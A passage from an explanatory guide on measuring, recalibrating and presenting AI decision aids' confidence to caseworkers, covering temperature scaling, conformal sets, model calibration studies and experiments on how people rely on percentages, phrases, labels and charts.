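Recalibration means adjusting an aid's confidence figures to match its record. In the simplest version, the office replaces "90%" with "75%". Temperature scaling, which *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (2026) describes as widely used, divides all the model's raw scores by a single number, the temperature, before converting them into probabilities. For a yes-or-no answer, a temperature of 2 amounts to taking the square root of the odds. A confidence of 90% means odds of 9 to 1, which become 3 to 1, or 75%. Similarly, 99% becomes about 91%, and 50% stays the same.

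Whoever fits the correction should use held-out cases, which the developers did not use to build the aid. A model usually does better on the examples it learned from, so a correction based on those would be too small. In an experiment on small language models, *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) set aside 20% of the cases to fit the temperature. The office then needs further cases to check whether the correction worked.

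Temperature scaling does not make the aid better at telling easy cases from hard ones. For a yes-or-no answer, it keeps the cases in the same order of confidence. It would also give employees and the self-employed the same 75%. Correcting each group separately could fix that if the office had enough checked cases for each.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction gives a set of answers that contains the right one at a rate the office chooses. Suppose the office wants 90% and has 99 held-out cases. For each case, it notes the probability that the aid gave to the right answer. It then ranks these probabilities from highest to lowest and takes the 90th, say 0.15. For a new applicant, the aid lists every answer with a probability of at least 0.15.

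An applicant with a 0.97 probability of being eligible gets a set containing only "eligible". One with a probability of 0.48 gets both "eligible" and "not eligible", so the aid in effect abstains. With ten possible answers, such as ten skin conditions a photograph might show, the set might contain three. As long as new cases come from the same mix as the held-out ones, the sets will contain the right answer at least 90% of the time on average, even if the aid's probabilities are badly calibrated.

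The 90% guarantee applies to all the answer sets together, not to each verdict. Suppose 50 of 100 applicants get a set containing both possible answers, which cannot be wrong. If ten of the other 50 get a single wrong answer, 90% of all the sets still contain the right answer, as guaranteed, but 20% of the single verdicts are wrong. A caseworker who saw "90% guaranteed" beside one of those verdicts would trust it too much.

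The 90% guarantee is an average over all applicants and may not hold for each group. The sets could contain the right answer for 95% of employees but only 70% of the self-employed, and still average 90% if a fifth of applicants are self-employed. The guarantee also stops holding when the kinds of cases change. And if past caseworker decisions are used as the right answers, the sets will contain what a caseworker would have decided, including the mistakes.

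### Doubt that more information would remove

A mother who left her rent blank and a man whose employer sets his hours each week may both have a 60% probability of being eligible. Giving her rent would settle her claim, but his claim depends on next month's earnings, which no document can show today.

Researchers call doubt epistemic if more information could remove it, and aleatoric if it could not. The caseworker should ask the mother how much rent she pays before deciding. For the man with irregular hours, waiting for more evidence would only delay his money, so she should apply whatever rule the office has for uncertain income and set a date to review the case.

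Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense recommend that a model abstain when its doubt is aleatoric, and look things up or get further training when it is epistemic. They class doubt caused by missing context as aleatoric. In a benefits office, though, a phone call can often supply that context, so sorting doubts by what the office can find out is more useful.

Standard calibration measures treat both kinds of doubt alike. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of doubt that the model cannot remove. Models were given a person's sex and current age and asked for the age at death, within a margin of 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. According to American life tables, even the best possible guesses would be right only 56.8% of the time on average, so an average confidence of about 57% is the highest that those facts could justify. An aid that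 shows a confidence figure should also state the cause of the doubt, such as "rent missing".

### Where a language model's confidence comes from

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and assigns each one a probability. Multiplying the probabilities of an answer's tokens gives the probability of that exact wording. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) point out that "Paris" and "It's Paris" are the same answer but split its probability between them. Developers often adjust the multiplied probability for length, since longer answers otherwise score lower. Many companies do not give customers access to token probabilities.

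A model's token probabilities also depend on the text that comes before the answer. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, took answers that five open models had already given and changed only the preceding text. Average token confidence was 15% after a bare question and 73% after the prompt that had originally produced the answers. In 8 of 20 combinations of model and question set, this change reversed whether token probabilities or the model's stated confidence looked better calibrated by expected calibration error (ECE).

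A developer can also base the confidence figure on agreement among repeated answers, by asking the same question many times, grouping the answers by meaning, and using the share of the most common one. This takes more computation, and a model can repeat the same mistake. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed sets of 50 answers to graduate-level science questions with four options. GPT-4.1, a 2025 model, gave the same answer at least 80% of the time on 77% of its questions, and 48% of those majority answers were wrong. A smaller check of three Claude models, including Opus 4.7, also found overconfidence in the most capable one.

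The developer can also prompt any chatbot for a confidence figure. But the chatbot's model generates this figure in the same way as the rest of its text. The figure's reliability depends on whether the model has any usable signal of its own errors and whether the figure accurately reflects that signal.

None of the three is clearly best. On 50 of the science questions, Ding found that agreement predicted which answers were right slightly better than stated confidence did, but the margins of error were wide. The model also gave a usable confidence figure for only 39 of the 50.

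### How well calibrated recent models are

Most measurements of recent commercial models use stated confidence. Michael and colleagues tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025, which stated 88% confidence on average and were right 79% of the time. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gave 15 somewhat newer models 200 multiple-choice questions, including some that only a person who had been at a particular place could answer. Five of the models had a worse Brier score than the 0.1875 a model would get by guessing at random and stating 25% confidence. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best (lowest) score, 0.103, close to the 0.105 of one human volunteer with internet access. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had the worst, 0.367, although it was one of its developer's newest models.

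*Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (2026) reports a test in which models, including some of the latest, had to name the author of a text and state their confidence.

| Model | Right | Average stated confidence | Right when it stated 25% or more | Wrong with 80% or more stated, as a share of all answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 16.9% | 14.9% | 76.2% | 0.4% |
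| Gemini 4 Carbon | 16.7% | 23.0% | 52.8% | 3.1% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 14.8% | 22.3% | 52.6% | 3.3% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 10.9% | 13.9% | 52.2% | 1.3% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 5% | 43% | – | 5.1% |

The first two models were almost equally accurate, but high confidence from Claude Opus 5.5 was a much better sign that it was right. DeepSeek's average confidence was more than eight times its accuracy.

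Models' confidence is still poorly calibrated on very hard questions. The leaderboard for Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam*, a test of 2,500 expert questions, reports a calibration error that gives extra weight to large gaps between confidence and accuracy. When the test first appeared, the models answered less than 10% of questions correctly and had calibration errors above 80 points. The leading model now answers 54.8% correctly, but its calibration error is still 39 points. Among the six highest-ranked models with a published figure, calibration errors range from 20 to 51 points.

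A model can also be well calibrated on one task and not on another. Gemini 3.1 Pro did well on *ConfidenceBench*, but on a chart-reading test in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026), its stated confidence averaged 97.8% and it was right 84.3% of the time. GPT-5.6 Sol's stated confidence averaged 97.9%, and it was right 97.1% of the time. An office that switched from GPT-5.6 Sol to Gemini 3.1 Pro could see almost the same confidence figure while the share of wrong answers rose about fivefold.

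The way a person asks can also change how much doubt a model expresses. In *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution*, Okumura (2026) gave four models statistics that showed a correlation but did not establish a cause. The models gave suitable warnings in 92% to 100% of trials when asked to assess the evidence academically, but in only 7% to 18% when asked for practical advice. A follow-up request to reconsider the causal relationships brought the warnings back in at least 71% of the cases for every model. People making a decision are likely to ask for practical advice, and without training they may not know to ask the follow-up question.

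### What post-training does

Developers first train a language model to predict the next token in a large body of text, then post-train this base model to follow instructions and hold conversations. Nakkiran and colleagues offer a theory of why the first stage should produce good calibration. If a base model puts 70% of its probability on answers that are right only 60% of the time, lowering that probability would improve its predictions, so training tends to correct the error. Post-training that rewards the answers people prefer does not have this corrective effect.

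Their results, from more than 650 tests, largely fit this theory. They measured a model's confidence by how many of its 50 answers to a question agreed. Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, but many post-trained models were not, and were usually overconfident. Reasoning step by step could also disrupt calibration, which the researchers attribute to the model being unable to predict the answer its reasoning will produce. Base models that reasoned through school mathematics were underconfident, because the most common answer was nearly always right even when many attempts reached a different one.

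Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, measured calibration in six open models. Instruction training raised accuracy by 3.7 points on average, but also raised expected calibration error (ECE) by 13.1 points. Putting the questions in the usual chat format raised ECE by another 2.7 points. The models were also more confident in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer presented as the user's, by 16 to 27 points depending on how the researchers asked. Presenting the model's answer as the user's before asking for a confidence figure reduced the calibration error, and developers can do the same.

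Post-training does not have to leave a model overconfident. Claude Opus 5.5, a post-trained model, slightly understated its confidence in the authorship test. *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning* (2026) reduced calibration error, with little loss of accuracy, by using label smoothing, which trains a model to be slightly less than certain of each example answer.

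### When the cases change

A calibration check describes the cases in its sample. Suppose the office has recalibrated its aid to state 75% confidence for both employees and the self-employed, although its answers are right 90% of the time for employees and 60% for the self-employed. If the self-employed grow from half of these cases to three quarters, the share of correct answers falls from 75% to 67.5%, even though the aid has not changed. A monthly check of 100 cases could easily miss this drop of 7.5 points, because its margin of error is more than eight points. The office would have to combine several months of checks or check more cases each month.

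Michael and colleagues found that models were overconfident on difficult question sets and underconfident on easy ones. When models had to guess an age at death to within one year, their average confidence was 34.2%, but the true probability was 9.6%. An office that tests an aid on simple applications may therefore find it underconfident, then discover that it is overconfident on complicated ones.

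Disorganised files may have a similar effect. Sánchez compared six models on financial questions, first with only the documents that contained the answer and then with many irrelevant documents added. Accuracy fell for all six, from 85.2% to 67.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and from 82.9% to 78.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol. He reports that the models stated the same confidence whether they were right or wrong. The test had only 41 questions, and some of his conclusions depended on the grading method. Still, an office that checks its aid on tidy files should repeat the check on files as they arrive.

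Calibration training reduces the error in confidence figures but doesn't remove it. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026), training cut the expected calibration error (ECE) of a confidence figure based on repeated answers from 17.6 to 9.7 points on familiar kinds of questions. On unfamiliar kinds, the ECE fell from 30.5 to 18.2 points, which was still higher than the ECE on familiar kinds before training.

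The office should repeat the check whenever the benefit rules, the application form, the instructions to the model or the model itself changes. A supplier may update the model without being asked, so the contract should require notice of updates.

### When to show no figure

An office should not display a confidence figure unless someone has checked it on cases like the office's own. The developer's documents are unlikely to contain that evidence. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense looked through the public reports for recent releases in nine model families, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found no calibration results.

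The office may have too few decided cases to check the figure for a new benefit, and its old results may no longer apply after a change in the rules. Either way, it should leave out the figure until it has new results. If the figure is accurate for employees but not for the self-employed, the office can show it for employees and refer the others. It should also drop a figure that is about the same for right and wrong answers, even if it matches the overall accuracy, because the caseworker cannot use it to decide which files need a closer look.

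If the confidence figure is removed but "not eligible" stays on the screen, users again see a verdict with no sign of how uncertain it is. The aid could instead show which facts it used and which are missing, and note that nobody has yet measured how often it is right about such cases. Where a wrong answer would do serious harm, the aid should give no verdict and refer the case.

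## Putting confidence into words, numbers and pictures

Suppose the grant agency has found that its aid's probabilities are accurate. It still has to decide what its caseworkers see. For an applicant in the doubtful group, with a 0.6 probability of being eligible, the screen could show any of the following.

| Format | What the screen shows |
|---|---|
| Percentage | "60% chance that this applicant is eligible. Approval needs more than 80%." |
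| Frequency | "Of every 10 applicants like this one, 6 are eligible and 4 are not." |
| Phrase | "This applicant is probably eligible, but that is far from certain." |
| Label | "Unclear: send to a reviewer." |

The phrase "probably eligible" is risky here because a caseworker who reads it may approve the grant. At this probability, approval loses the agency an average of 1.6 points, compared with 0.3 for a referral. The label omits the probability but gives the next step.

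Research offers only partial guidance on which format to choose. *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), a study of chatbots that express confidence in percentages, category labels or ordinary sentences, notes that it is still unclear how these styles affect people's perceptions.

### Percentages

Markus, Daling and colleagues (2025) report in *Investigating the Impact of Confidence Scores in AI-Based Decision Support Systems* that people tend to prefer numbers to symbols and to think they can interpret the numbers. But the meaning of a percentage can depend on how many options there are. If there are two, 50% means they are equally likely, but if there are ten, an option at 50% may be far ahead because the other nine share the rest.

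A percentage beside a verdict can also be ambiguous, since "Not eligible, 60%" could mean that the refusal is probably right or that the applicant is probably eligible. A full sentence that names the event, such as "There is a 60% chance that this applicant is eligible", avoids the confusion.

Markus and colleagues also warn that users may give too much weight to small differences. A caseworker might treat 79% and 81% as meaningfully different, even though a check on 200 cases leaves a margin of error of several points. Rounding to the nearest 5% or 10% helps, as long as the aid applies its own cutoffs before rounding.

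Percentages suit users who make many similar decisions and can learn what the numbers mean in practice. The screen should also show the threshold for acting. Without it, a caseworker might reasonably treat anything above 50% as a yes, even if the agency requires more than 80%.

### Frequencies

Researchers have recommended frequencies since the 2000s because many people struggle with probabilities. According to *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Based Decision Support Systems* (Markus, Borowski and Isenhardt, 2026), the evidence that frequencies work better than percentages is inconclusive.

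One practical advantage of a frequency is that it makes the reader think of a group of people. Someone who reads "Of every 10 applicants like this one, 6 are eligible" may ask what "like this one" means, and the agency needs a good answer. In the calibration example, "right in 75 of 100 cases like this" would have been false for employees and for the self-employed. The screen should name the group, such as "self-employed applicants with irregular income".

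The wording "6 of 10" may also suggest that the agency looked at only ten files, so the screen could add how many decided cases the figure is based on. Using the same total every time makes outputs easier to compare, since few people can quickly rank 17 of 20 against 41 of 50. Stating both counts also helps, because "6 are eligible" draws attention away from the 4 who are not.

Frequencies are a sensible choice for someone who sees a single output, such as the mother checking her own eligibility at home, but they do not work for a new benefit with no past cases.

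### Phrases

Chatbots usually express doubt in words, if at all. Readers can generally tell whether a phrase signals more or less confidence, but they can react very differently to similar phrases. *Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) measured how often people in a simulated trivia task relied on an answer, depending on the phrase that introduced it.

| Words before the answer | How often people relied on it |
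|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "While there is some uncertainty, I would guess" | 16% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I'm fairly sure it's" | 68% |
| "I'm pretty confident it's" | 84% |
| "I am certain it's" | 96% |

People relied on "pretty confident" far more often than on "pretty sure", though a writer might use the two interchangeably. The results are all multiples of four, which suggests only about 25 judgements per phrase, so the smaller gaps may be due to chance.

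In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) studied how much of a model's uncertainty its answers convey to readers. They used GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o, all now outdated. Each of the 301 participants saw 40 questions with a model's answer and explanation, and estimated the probability that each answer was right. Participants did not see the probability the model assigned to the answer.

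With the models' ordinary explanations, people overestimated how often the answers were right. They were also poor at telling right answers from wrong ones. Given one right and one wrong answer picked at random, the models assigned the higher probability to the right one 75% to 78% of the time, while people did so only 59% to 60% of the time (guessing would achieve 50%).

The researchers then had the models begin with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", and varied the length of the explanation. People were least confident in answers that began with "I am not sure" and most confident in those that began with "I am sure". Longer explanations also raised their confidence, but did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. If a developer adds "I am not sure" to the start of a long, fluent explanation, the length may therefore undo part of the phrase's effect. Steyvers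 and colleagues suggest that training on human preferences may contribute to the problem, because people prefer long, detailed answers.

Matching the wording to the model's probability brought participants' confidence in its answers closer to that probability. The researchers simulated this by keeping only the cases in which the wording happened to match. Participants could better tell when the model was likely to be wrong, but their own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not become more accurate because they lacked the knowledge to find the right one.

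It also matters whether an aid expresses doubt in the first person or impersonally. In *"I'm Not Sure, But…"*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) asked 404 people eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions. Most participants saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, adapted from responses Microsoft's Copilot gave in 2023. Half of these answers were wrong. One group saw first-person phrases such as "I'm not sure, but it seems" on half of the answers, and another saw impersonal ones such as "It's not clear, but it seems". Everyone could look things up.

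| Group | Agreed with the AI's answer | Answered correctly | Willingness to trust and use the AI (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI, no doubt expressed | 80.9% | 63.9% | 3.25 |
| AI, "I'm not sure, but…" | 74.8% | 72.8% | 2.91 |
| AI, "It's not clear, but…" | 77.6% | 67.9% | 3.36 |
| No AI | 58.4% | 74.2% | – |

Expressing doubt in the first person significantly reduced agreement with the AI and increased accuracy. Impersonal wording changed both in the same direction, but too little to rule out chance. People without AI did about as well as the best group with it, largely because the AI was right only half the time.

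Phrases are the natural choice for a chatbot that answers in sentences. A developer should choose a few, test how people interpret them, and assign each to a fixed range of confidence scores that have been checked against the model's actual accuracy. If the model generates its own wording, "pretty sure" may mean 60% in one answer and 90% in the next.

### Coarse labels

A label such as "high", "low" or "needs review" replaces a range of probabilities with one category. Dreyfuss and Hoong (2025) argue in *Calibrated Coarsening* that removing this information can improve decisions when people misuse the exact figure.

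Suppose a loan applicant has a 60% chance of repaying, and wrongly approving is as bad as wrongly refusing. With no other information, a loan officer should approve, but one who finds 60% worrying will refuse. If the screen shows only "above 50%", the officer can't tell this applicant from one with a 95% chance and is likely to approve both. The label helps here by grouping an applicant the officer would have wrongly refused with others the officer would have approved anyway.

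The coarsening is "calibrated" because of where the cut-off is placed. In the theory, if the designer cannot see what the user knows, a good cut-off is roughly the probability at which someone relying on the AI alone would switch from no to yes. If the two kinds of error are equally bad, that is 50%. For the grant agency, it would be 80% if the agency could only grant or refuse.

Dreyfuss and Hoong tested this with 150 loan specialists, who reviewed simplified versions of real applications and earned 10 cents for each correct decision. Some saw no AI output, and others saw the AI's exact probability. Three other groups saw only whether the probability was above a cut-off, which was 30% for one group, 50% for another and 70% for the third.

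The specialists who saw a label based on a 50% cut-off were 4 percentage points more accurate than those who saw the exact probability and 6 points more accurate than those without AI. They also did better than the groups with the other two cut-offs, so the benefit of a simpler output depended on the cut-off. They decided about 7% faster than the specialists who saw the exact probability. When participants could choose, more than half preferred a label or no AI to the exact probability.

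Less experienced specialists did worse alone but gained more from AI, which is encouraging for a new caseworker. But the participants were professionals, and their own review of the application added nothing to the AI's score, so the best policy was to follow the score. The researchers' theory covers users who have information of their own, but this experiment did not test whether a label helps them. If the aid makes a mistake because it has not read a letter in a benefits file, a label that makes the caseworker follow the aid more often will also make her more likely to follow that mistake.

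A two-way label also brings back the original problem. "Below 80%" covers both the doubtful grant applicant at 60% and the weak one at 10%, just as "not eligible" did. The agency can avoid this by using three labels with cut-offs at its referral limits:

| Probability of being eligible | Label |
|---|---|
| Above 92.5% | Grant |
| 30% to 92.5% | Unclear: send to a reviewer |
| Below 30% | Refuse |

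Dreyfuss and Hoong did not test this version, so the agency would have to. Its advantage is that every label corresponds to a different action, whereas a label such as "medium confidence" leaves each caseworker to decide what to do. The agency could still let reviewers look up the exact figure, since they have to decide the case on its merits.

### Colours and highlighting

A traffic-light display uses colour as a coarse label for confidence. It is quick to read, but most people have learned that green means go and red means stop, so they can take the colour as an instruction when the designer meant it only as a description. The cut-offs also need checking for overlaps and gaps. An example in the 2025 paper by Markus and colleagues makes scores above 0.70 green, those from 0.50 to 0.79 yellow and those below 0.40 red, so a score of 0.75 would be both green and yellow, and 0.45 would have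 no colour.

In their 2026 experiment, Markus and colleagues compared traffic lights with decimal numbers. They asked 104 people, about half of them students, to answer customer emails for a company that sells Wi-Fi adapters. For each email, a simulated AI ranked eight prepared replies. Participants learned that its first choice was right 80% of the time. For two of the ten emails, the AI ranked the right reply second.

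| What the AI showed for its first choice and the right reply | Correct with decimals | Correct with traffic lights |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 and 0.24, or yellow and red | 51 of 53 | 43 of 51 |
| 0.57 and 0.43, or both yellow | 35 of 53 | 45 of 51 |

Participants who saw traffic lights did worse than those who saw decimals when the right reply was marked red. They did better when both replies were yellow, perhaps because the tie made them read the replies, whereas 0.57 still looked like a winner over 0.43. The paper is inconsistent about which email had the red light, but participants who saw decimals did better on both possible emails. The groups also differed on one other email, which the AI had answered correctly, and the researchers could not explain why. Each email had the same AI ranking for all participants, so the content of an email may have mattered as much as the display. Every group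 saw a confidence display, so the experiment cannot show whether either format was better than none.

Colours suit a quick first sort, such as ordering a queue of files. Each colour should be paired with a word, since some users cannot tell red from green. An aid should not colour an option red merely because another option scores higher.

Highlighting marks the doubtful parts of a longer text to draw readers' attention to them. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), a large experiment on people using a language model to make decisions, found that marking doubt on individual tokens made people agree with the AI more often without helping them detect errors. A single uncertainty rating for the whole answer instead reduced people's confidence in their own final answers.

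This may be because people take unmarked text as verified. If the aid highlights the mother's rent, the caseworker may check it but miss the error in the wages. The experiment also tested marking doubt about the relationships stated in an answer. People who saw these marks clicked fewer links, searched the web less and reported relying more on the AI, although they did not agree with it more often. They may have treated the display as a substitute for checking. Highlighting is therefore safer for facts known to be missing or contradictory, such as a blank rent box, than for words that the model assigned a low probability.

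### Charts

Charts can show a range of possible values, which matters when people want to know how much they will receive or how long a decision will take. Common versions include error bars and violin plots. A violin plot is widest at the most likely values. Markus and colleagues report that critics consider such graphics too complex.

Showing people the uncertainty in a model's predictions can even make them follow the model more. In *When Does Uncertainty Matter?* (2020), 190 people estimated rents with a model's help. They agreed more with its predictions when they saw the model's distribution of possible values, whatever its shape or width. The effect may depend on how much people know about machine learning and the subject. A wide distribution should have made them more cautious, so they may have taken the chart mainly as a sign that the model was carefully built.

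*Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) tested forecasts with a small group of specialists, who were significantly less confident in their decisions when the forecast showed its uncertainty. Their confidence was not significantly related to how well they performed. By contrast, earlier studies cited in the paper found that showing a range made people more confident. The paper suggests that the effect depends on the field and the type of chart.

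For a yes-or-no decision, a chart of a probability adds little to the number. A row of ten icons with six shaded is easier to explain than a curve because it shows a frequency. For an amount, a plain sentence may be enough: "Most families like yours receive between $180 and $310 a month."

### Short sets of possible answers

An aid can also show uncertainty by listing more than one answer, as with the conformal sets described earlier. People can use such a list without knowing any statistics, but they may not realise that a longer list means greater uncertainty.

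Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, ran a randomised trial with members of the public. Participants named an object in a photograph shown for less than a quarter of a second, identified the emotion in an online comment, or classified a name in a sentence. For each task, 50 people had no help, 50 always saw the model's top three answers, and 50 saw a conformal set. The two kinds of list contained the right answer about equally often, and participants learned how often.

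In all three tasks, people answered significantly more accurately with conformal sets than with no help or with fixed lists of three answers. On the emotion task, for example, they were right 59.1% of the time with conformal sets and 55.4% with fixed lists. Conformal sets averaged 1.7 to 2.5 answers, depending on the task, and people gained most when the set contained a single answer. When a follow-up on the emotion task used less efficient sets, which averaged 2.8 answers instead of 2.5, accuracy fell to 56.9%.

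The trial had no group that saw one answer with a percentage, so it does not show that sets are better than a number. In the emotion and name tasks, people shown sets were less accurate than the model's first choice alone. The model was poor at recognising objects such as bandages and batteries, and people shown its sets tended to do worse on these than people without help. Participants also practised on 20 examples and saw the right answer after each decision, favourable conditions that a benefits office can rarely offer.

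The more basic objection in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) is that there is no single best way for a person to use a set. Suppose the aid lists every answer with a probability of at least 0.15. An applicant with a 0.84 probability of being eligible and one with a 0.16 probability both get "eligible or not eligible", even though a grant agency that had to grant or refuse each application should grant the first and refuse the second.

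Sets are therefore a poor format for yes-or-no questions, where a set containing both answers gives the caseworker no more information than "unclear" would. They are more useful when there are several possible answers and the user can check each one. If the mother asks which programmes might help her, three names she can look up are more useful than one name with "55%" beside it.

### Does showing confidence improve decisions?

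Those who favour showing confidence argue that it helps people decide when to follow an aid and when to look further. In an online experiment in *Using AI Uncertainty Quantification to Improve Human Decision-Making*, people made better decisions when shown calibrated uncertainty for each case than when shown the AI's predictions alone. In *Understanding Uncertainty*, Prabhudesai, Yang and colleagues (2023) studied how lay decision-makers interpret an AI's uncertainty. According to Markus and colleagues, the study found that communicating uncertainty can reduce over-reliance by making people slow down and think analytically when the AI is very uncertain.

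Sceptics reply that confidence displays often change how much people trust the aid without helping them tell its right answers from its wrong ones. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) describes a study by Zhang and colleagues in which showing the AI's confidence did not improve decisions, because people struggled with the same cases as the AI. It also describes research in which hedged answers made people less confident and less likely to accept them, but no more accurate.

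Part of the disagreement disappears when one asks what else people had to go on.

| Experiment | Evidence people had besides the AI | Effect on decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | They could search the web | First-person doubt improved accuracy |
| Cresswell and colleagues | They could judge the picture or text themselves | Conformal sets improved accuracy |
| Steyvers and colleagues | Very little, as most lacked the knowledge | Matched wording did not improve accuracy |
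| Dreyfuss and Hoong | Nothing that the AI's score did not already reflect | A well-placed label improved accuracy |

When Steyvers's participants overrode the AI, they were right 33% of the time, while the AI was right on 39% of those questions. Knowing that an answer was doubtful didn't help them find a better one. Kim's participants could respond to doubt by searching, and they reported doing so more often when the AI expressed doubt in the first person. Dreyfuss and Hoong's label instead improved results by getting people to follow an AI that was more accurate than they were. An office that wants its staff to catch errors can't count on that kind of improvement. It has to give the caseworker a way to act on a doubtful verdict, such as opening the right document, phoning the applicant or referring the case.

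The doubt also has to appear on answers that are likely to be wrong. In Kim's experiment, it appeared on randomly chosen answers. When the AI was wrong, first-person doubt raised the share of people who answered correctly from 43.6% to 52.0%. When the AI was right, it lowered the share from 92.2% to 89.2%. If these figures held elsewhere, first-person doubt would improve overall accuracy only if more than about 26% of the answers carrying it were wrong. The threshold for the impersonal wording is about 43%, because that wording lowered accuracy more when the AI was right. These thresholds are rough, since they come from an exploratory analysis, but they show why an aid should not hedge every answer. A chatbot that adds "I'm not sure" to answers that are right 95% of the time would probably make its users less accurate.

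High confidence in a wrong answer is the more serious danger. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people's confidence in their own decisions depended more on how certain the AI was than on whether its advice was correct, although both differences were small. In the earlier example, the aid gave 90% confidence to 100 verdicts on self-employed people, 40 of which were wrong. A caseworker who opens only files below 80% would miss all 40 errors. Without the confidence figure, she might have opened some of those files.

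Kim's results give no sign that expressing doubt about some answers makes people trust the rest too much. When the AI was wrong and expressed no doubt, 33% of people who never saw any doubt answered correctly, as did 33% of those who saw impersonal doubt on other answers and 44% of those who saw first-person doubt. An aid that hedges more selectively might have a different effect, because users could learn that answers without expressed doubt are usually right.

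The benefit of disclosure also depends on what people expect from the aid. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, Bhattacharya, Dugar and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of disclosing an AI's overall accuracy, rather than giving a figure for each case. Participants read transcripts of an old television show and tried to identify which of three contestants was telling the truth. They then saw the AI's guess and could switch to it. The researchers chose transcripts so that the AI was right 20%, 40% or 60% of the time, and told only some participants the accuracy rate.

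Participants who did not know that the AI was right only 20% of the time did significantly worse after seeing its guesses than they had alone. Knowing its accuracy prevented this. When the AI was right 60% of the time, it helped people whether or not they knew its accuracy, because they expected roughly that level. An office should therefore state an aid's overall accuracy when it is lower than users are likely to assume. But the same statement applies to every case, so the caseworker cannot use it to decide which file to open.

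### Does admitting doubt cost trust?

Developers may fear that users will abandon an aid that expresses doubt. Kim's experiment partly supports this. Doubt phrased in the first person reduced participants' willingness to trust and use the AI from 3.25 to 2.91 on the five-point scale. One participant called the system "very non-committal". But participants' beliefs about how trustworthy the system was did not change significantly, and doubt phrased impersonally did not reduce their willingness to use it.

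Lower trust was appropriate here because the AI was wrong half the time. The group that liked the system least was also the most accurate of the three groups with AI. As with abstention, user satisfaction would have been a poor guide for the developer.

The harm from lost trust depends on what else the user can turn to. The caseworker must use the office's aid, so trusting it less does harm only if she starts to reject its correct verdicts. The mother at home can leave a chatbot that expresses doubt for one that answers firmly, whether or not the firm answer is right. An answer that gives the reason for the doubt and a next step, such as "I can't tell without your rent. The office can work it out if you bring your lease," may be more useful to her than "I'm not sure" alone. Most of Kim's participants who saw the AI express doubt took it to mean that the AI could not answer that question.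 A few suspected other motives, such as avoiding liability, and giving a specific reason makes that suspicion less likely.

Kim and colleagues warn that first-person wording ("I") may strengthen a confident message as well as a doubtful one. A chatbot could therefore write "I'm not sure" when its checked confidence is low. When its confidence is high, it could point to the rule or document instead of writing "I'm certain".

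Many chatbots display the same general warning beneath every answer, so the warning does not show which answers are doubtful. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026) studied warnings for people seeking health information from chatbots. It measured participants' trust and confidence, but not whether they relied on the right answers. Participants saw the warning only once, so it is unclear whether the effects last. The sample also limits what the study can show about people with low digital or health literacy, who may be most at risk.

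Experience with an aid may influence users more than anything it displays. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* cites a study by Rechkemmer and Yin in which people's acceptance of an AI's answers depended more on the accuracy they had observed than on the AI's stated confidence. A caseworker who rarely hears of wrongful refusals may stop noticing the word "unclear" on the screen unless someone shows her how the cases marked that way ended.

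## Getting users to judge before they accept

A caseworker who sees "unclear" or "60%" on her screen can still confirm an answer without opening the file. Whether she opens it first depends partly on the steps she has to take before she can confirm. The table shows six ways to handle the mother's application.

| Design | What the caseworker does, in order |
|---|---|
| Verdict first | Reads "not eligible", looks at as much of the file as she likes, then confirms or overrides |
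| Answer first | Reads the file, records her own answer, sees the aid's answer, then keeps or changes hers |
| Output on request | Reads the file, clicks a button if she wants the aid's answer, then decides |
| Forced pause | Reads "not eligible", waits ten seconds until the buttons work, then decides |
| Evidence without a verdict | Picks a possible answer, reads the facts for and against it, does the same for the other answer, then decides |
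| Second opinion | Reads the aid's verdict beside an answer from a colleague or another model, then decides |

Most aids use the first design, which is the quickest and asks for the least thought.

### Cognitive forcing

Cognitive forcing puts an obstacle in the user's way, such as a checklist or a timer that prevents a quick answer (*Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think*, Communications of the ACM). Buçinca and colleagues (2021) tested it with about 200 people recruited online. When a simulated AI gave deliberately wrong suggestions, people who met these obstacles did better than people who received explanations. But they disliked the obstacles, and those who benefited most were already inclined to think things through.

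Both drawbacks matter in practice. The mother at home can close a chatbot that makes her wait, and the caseworker, who can't close her tool, can read her email until the timer runs out. If the step mostly helps people who like to think, the colleagues who most need help may benefit least.

Answering first slows the user down and also records what she thought before she saw the aid's answer. Suppose the aid is right on 85% of files, the caseworker alone is right on 70%, and their errors are unrelated. On 200 files, the results would be as follows.

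| | Aid right | Aid wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworker right | 119 | 21 |
| Caseworker wrong | 51 | 9 |

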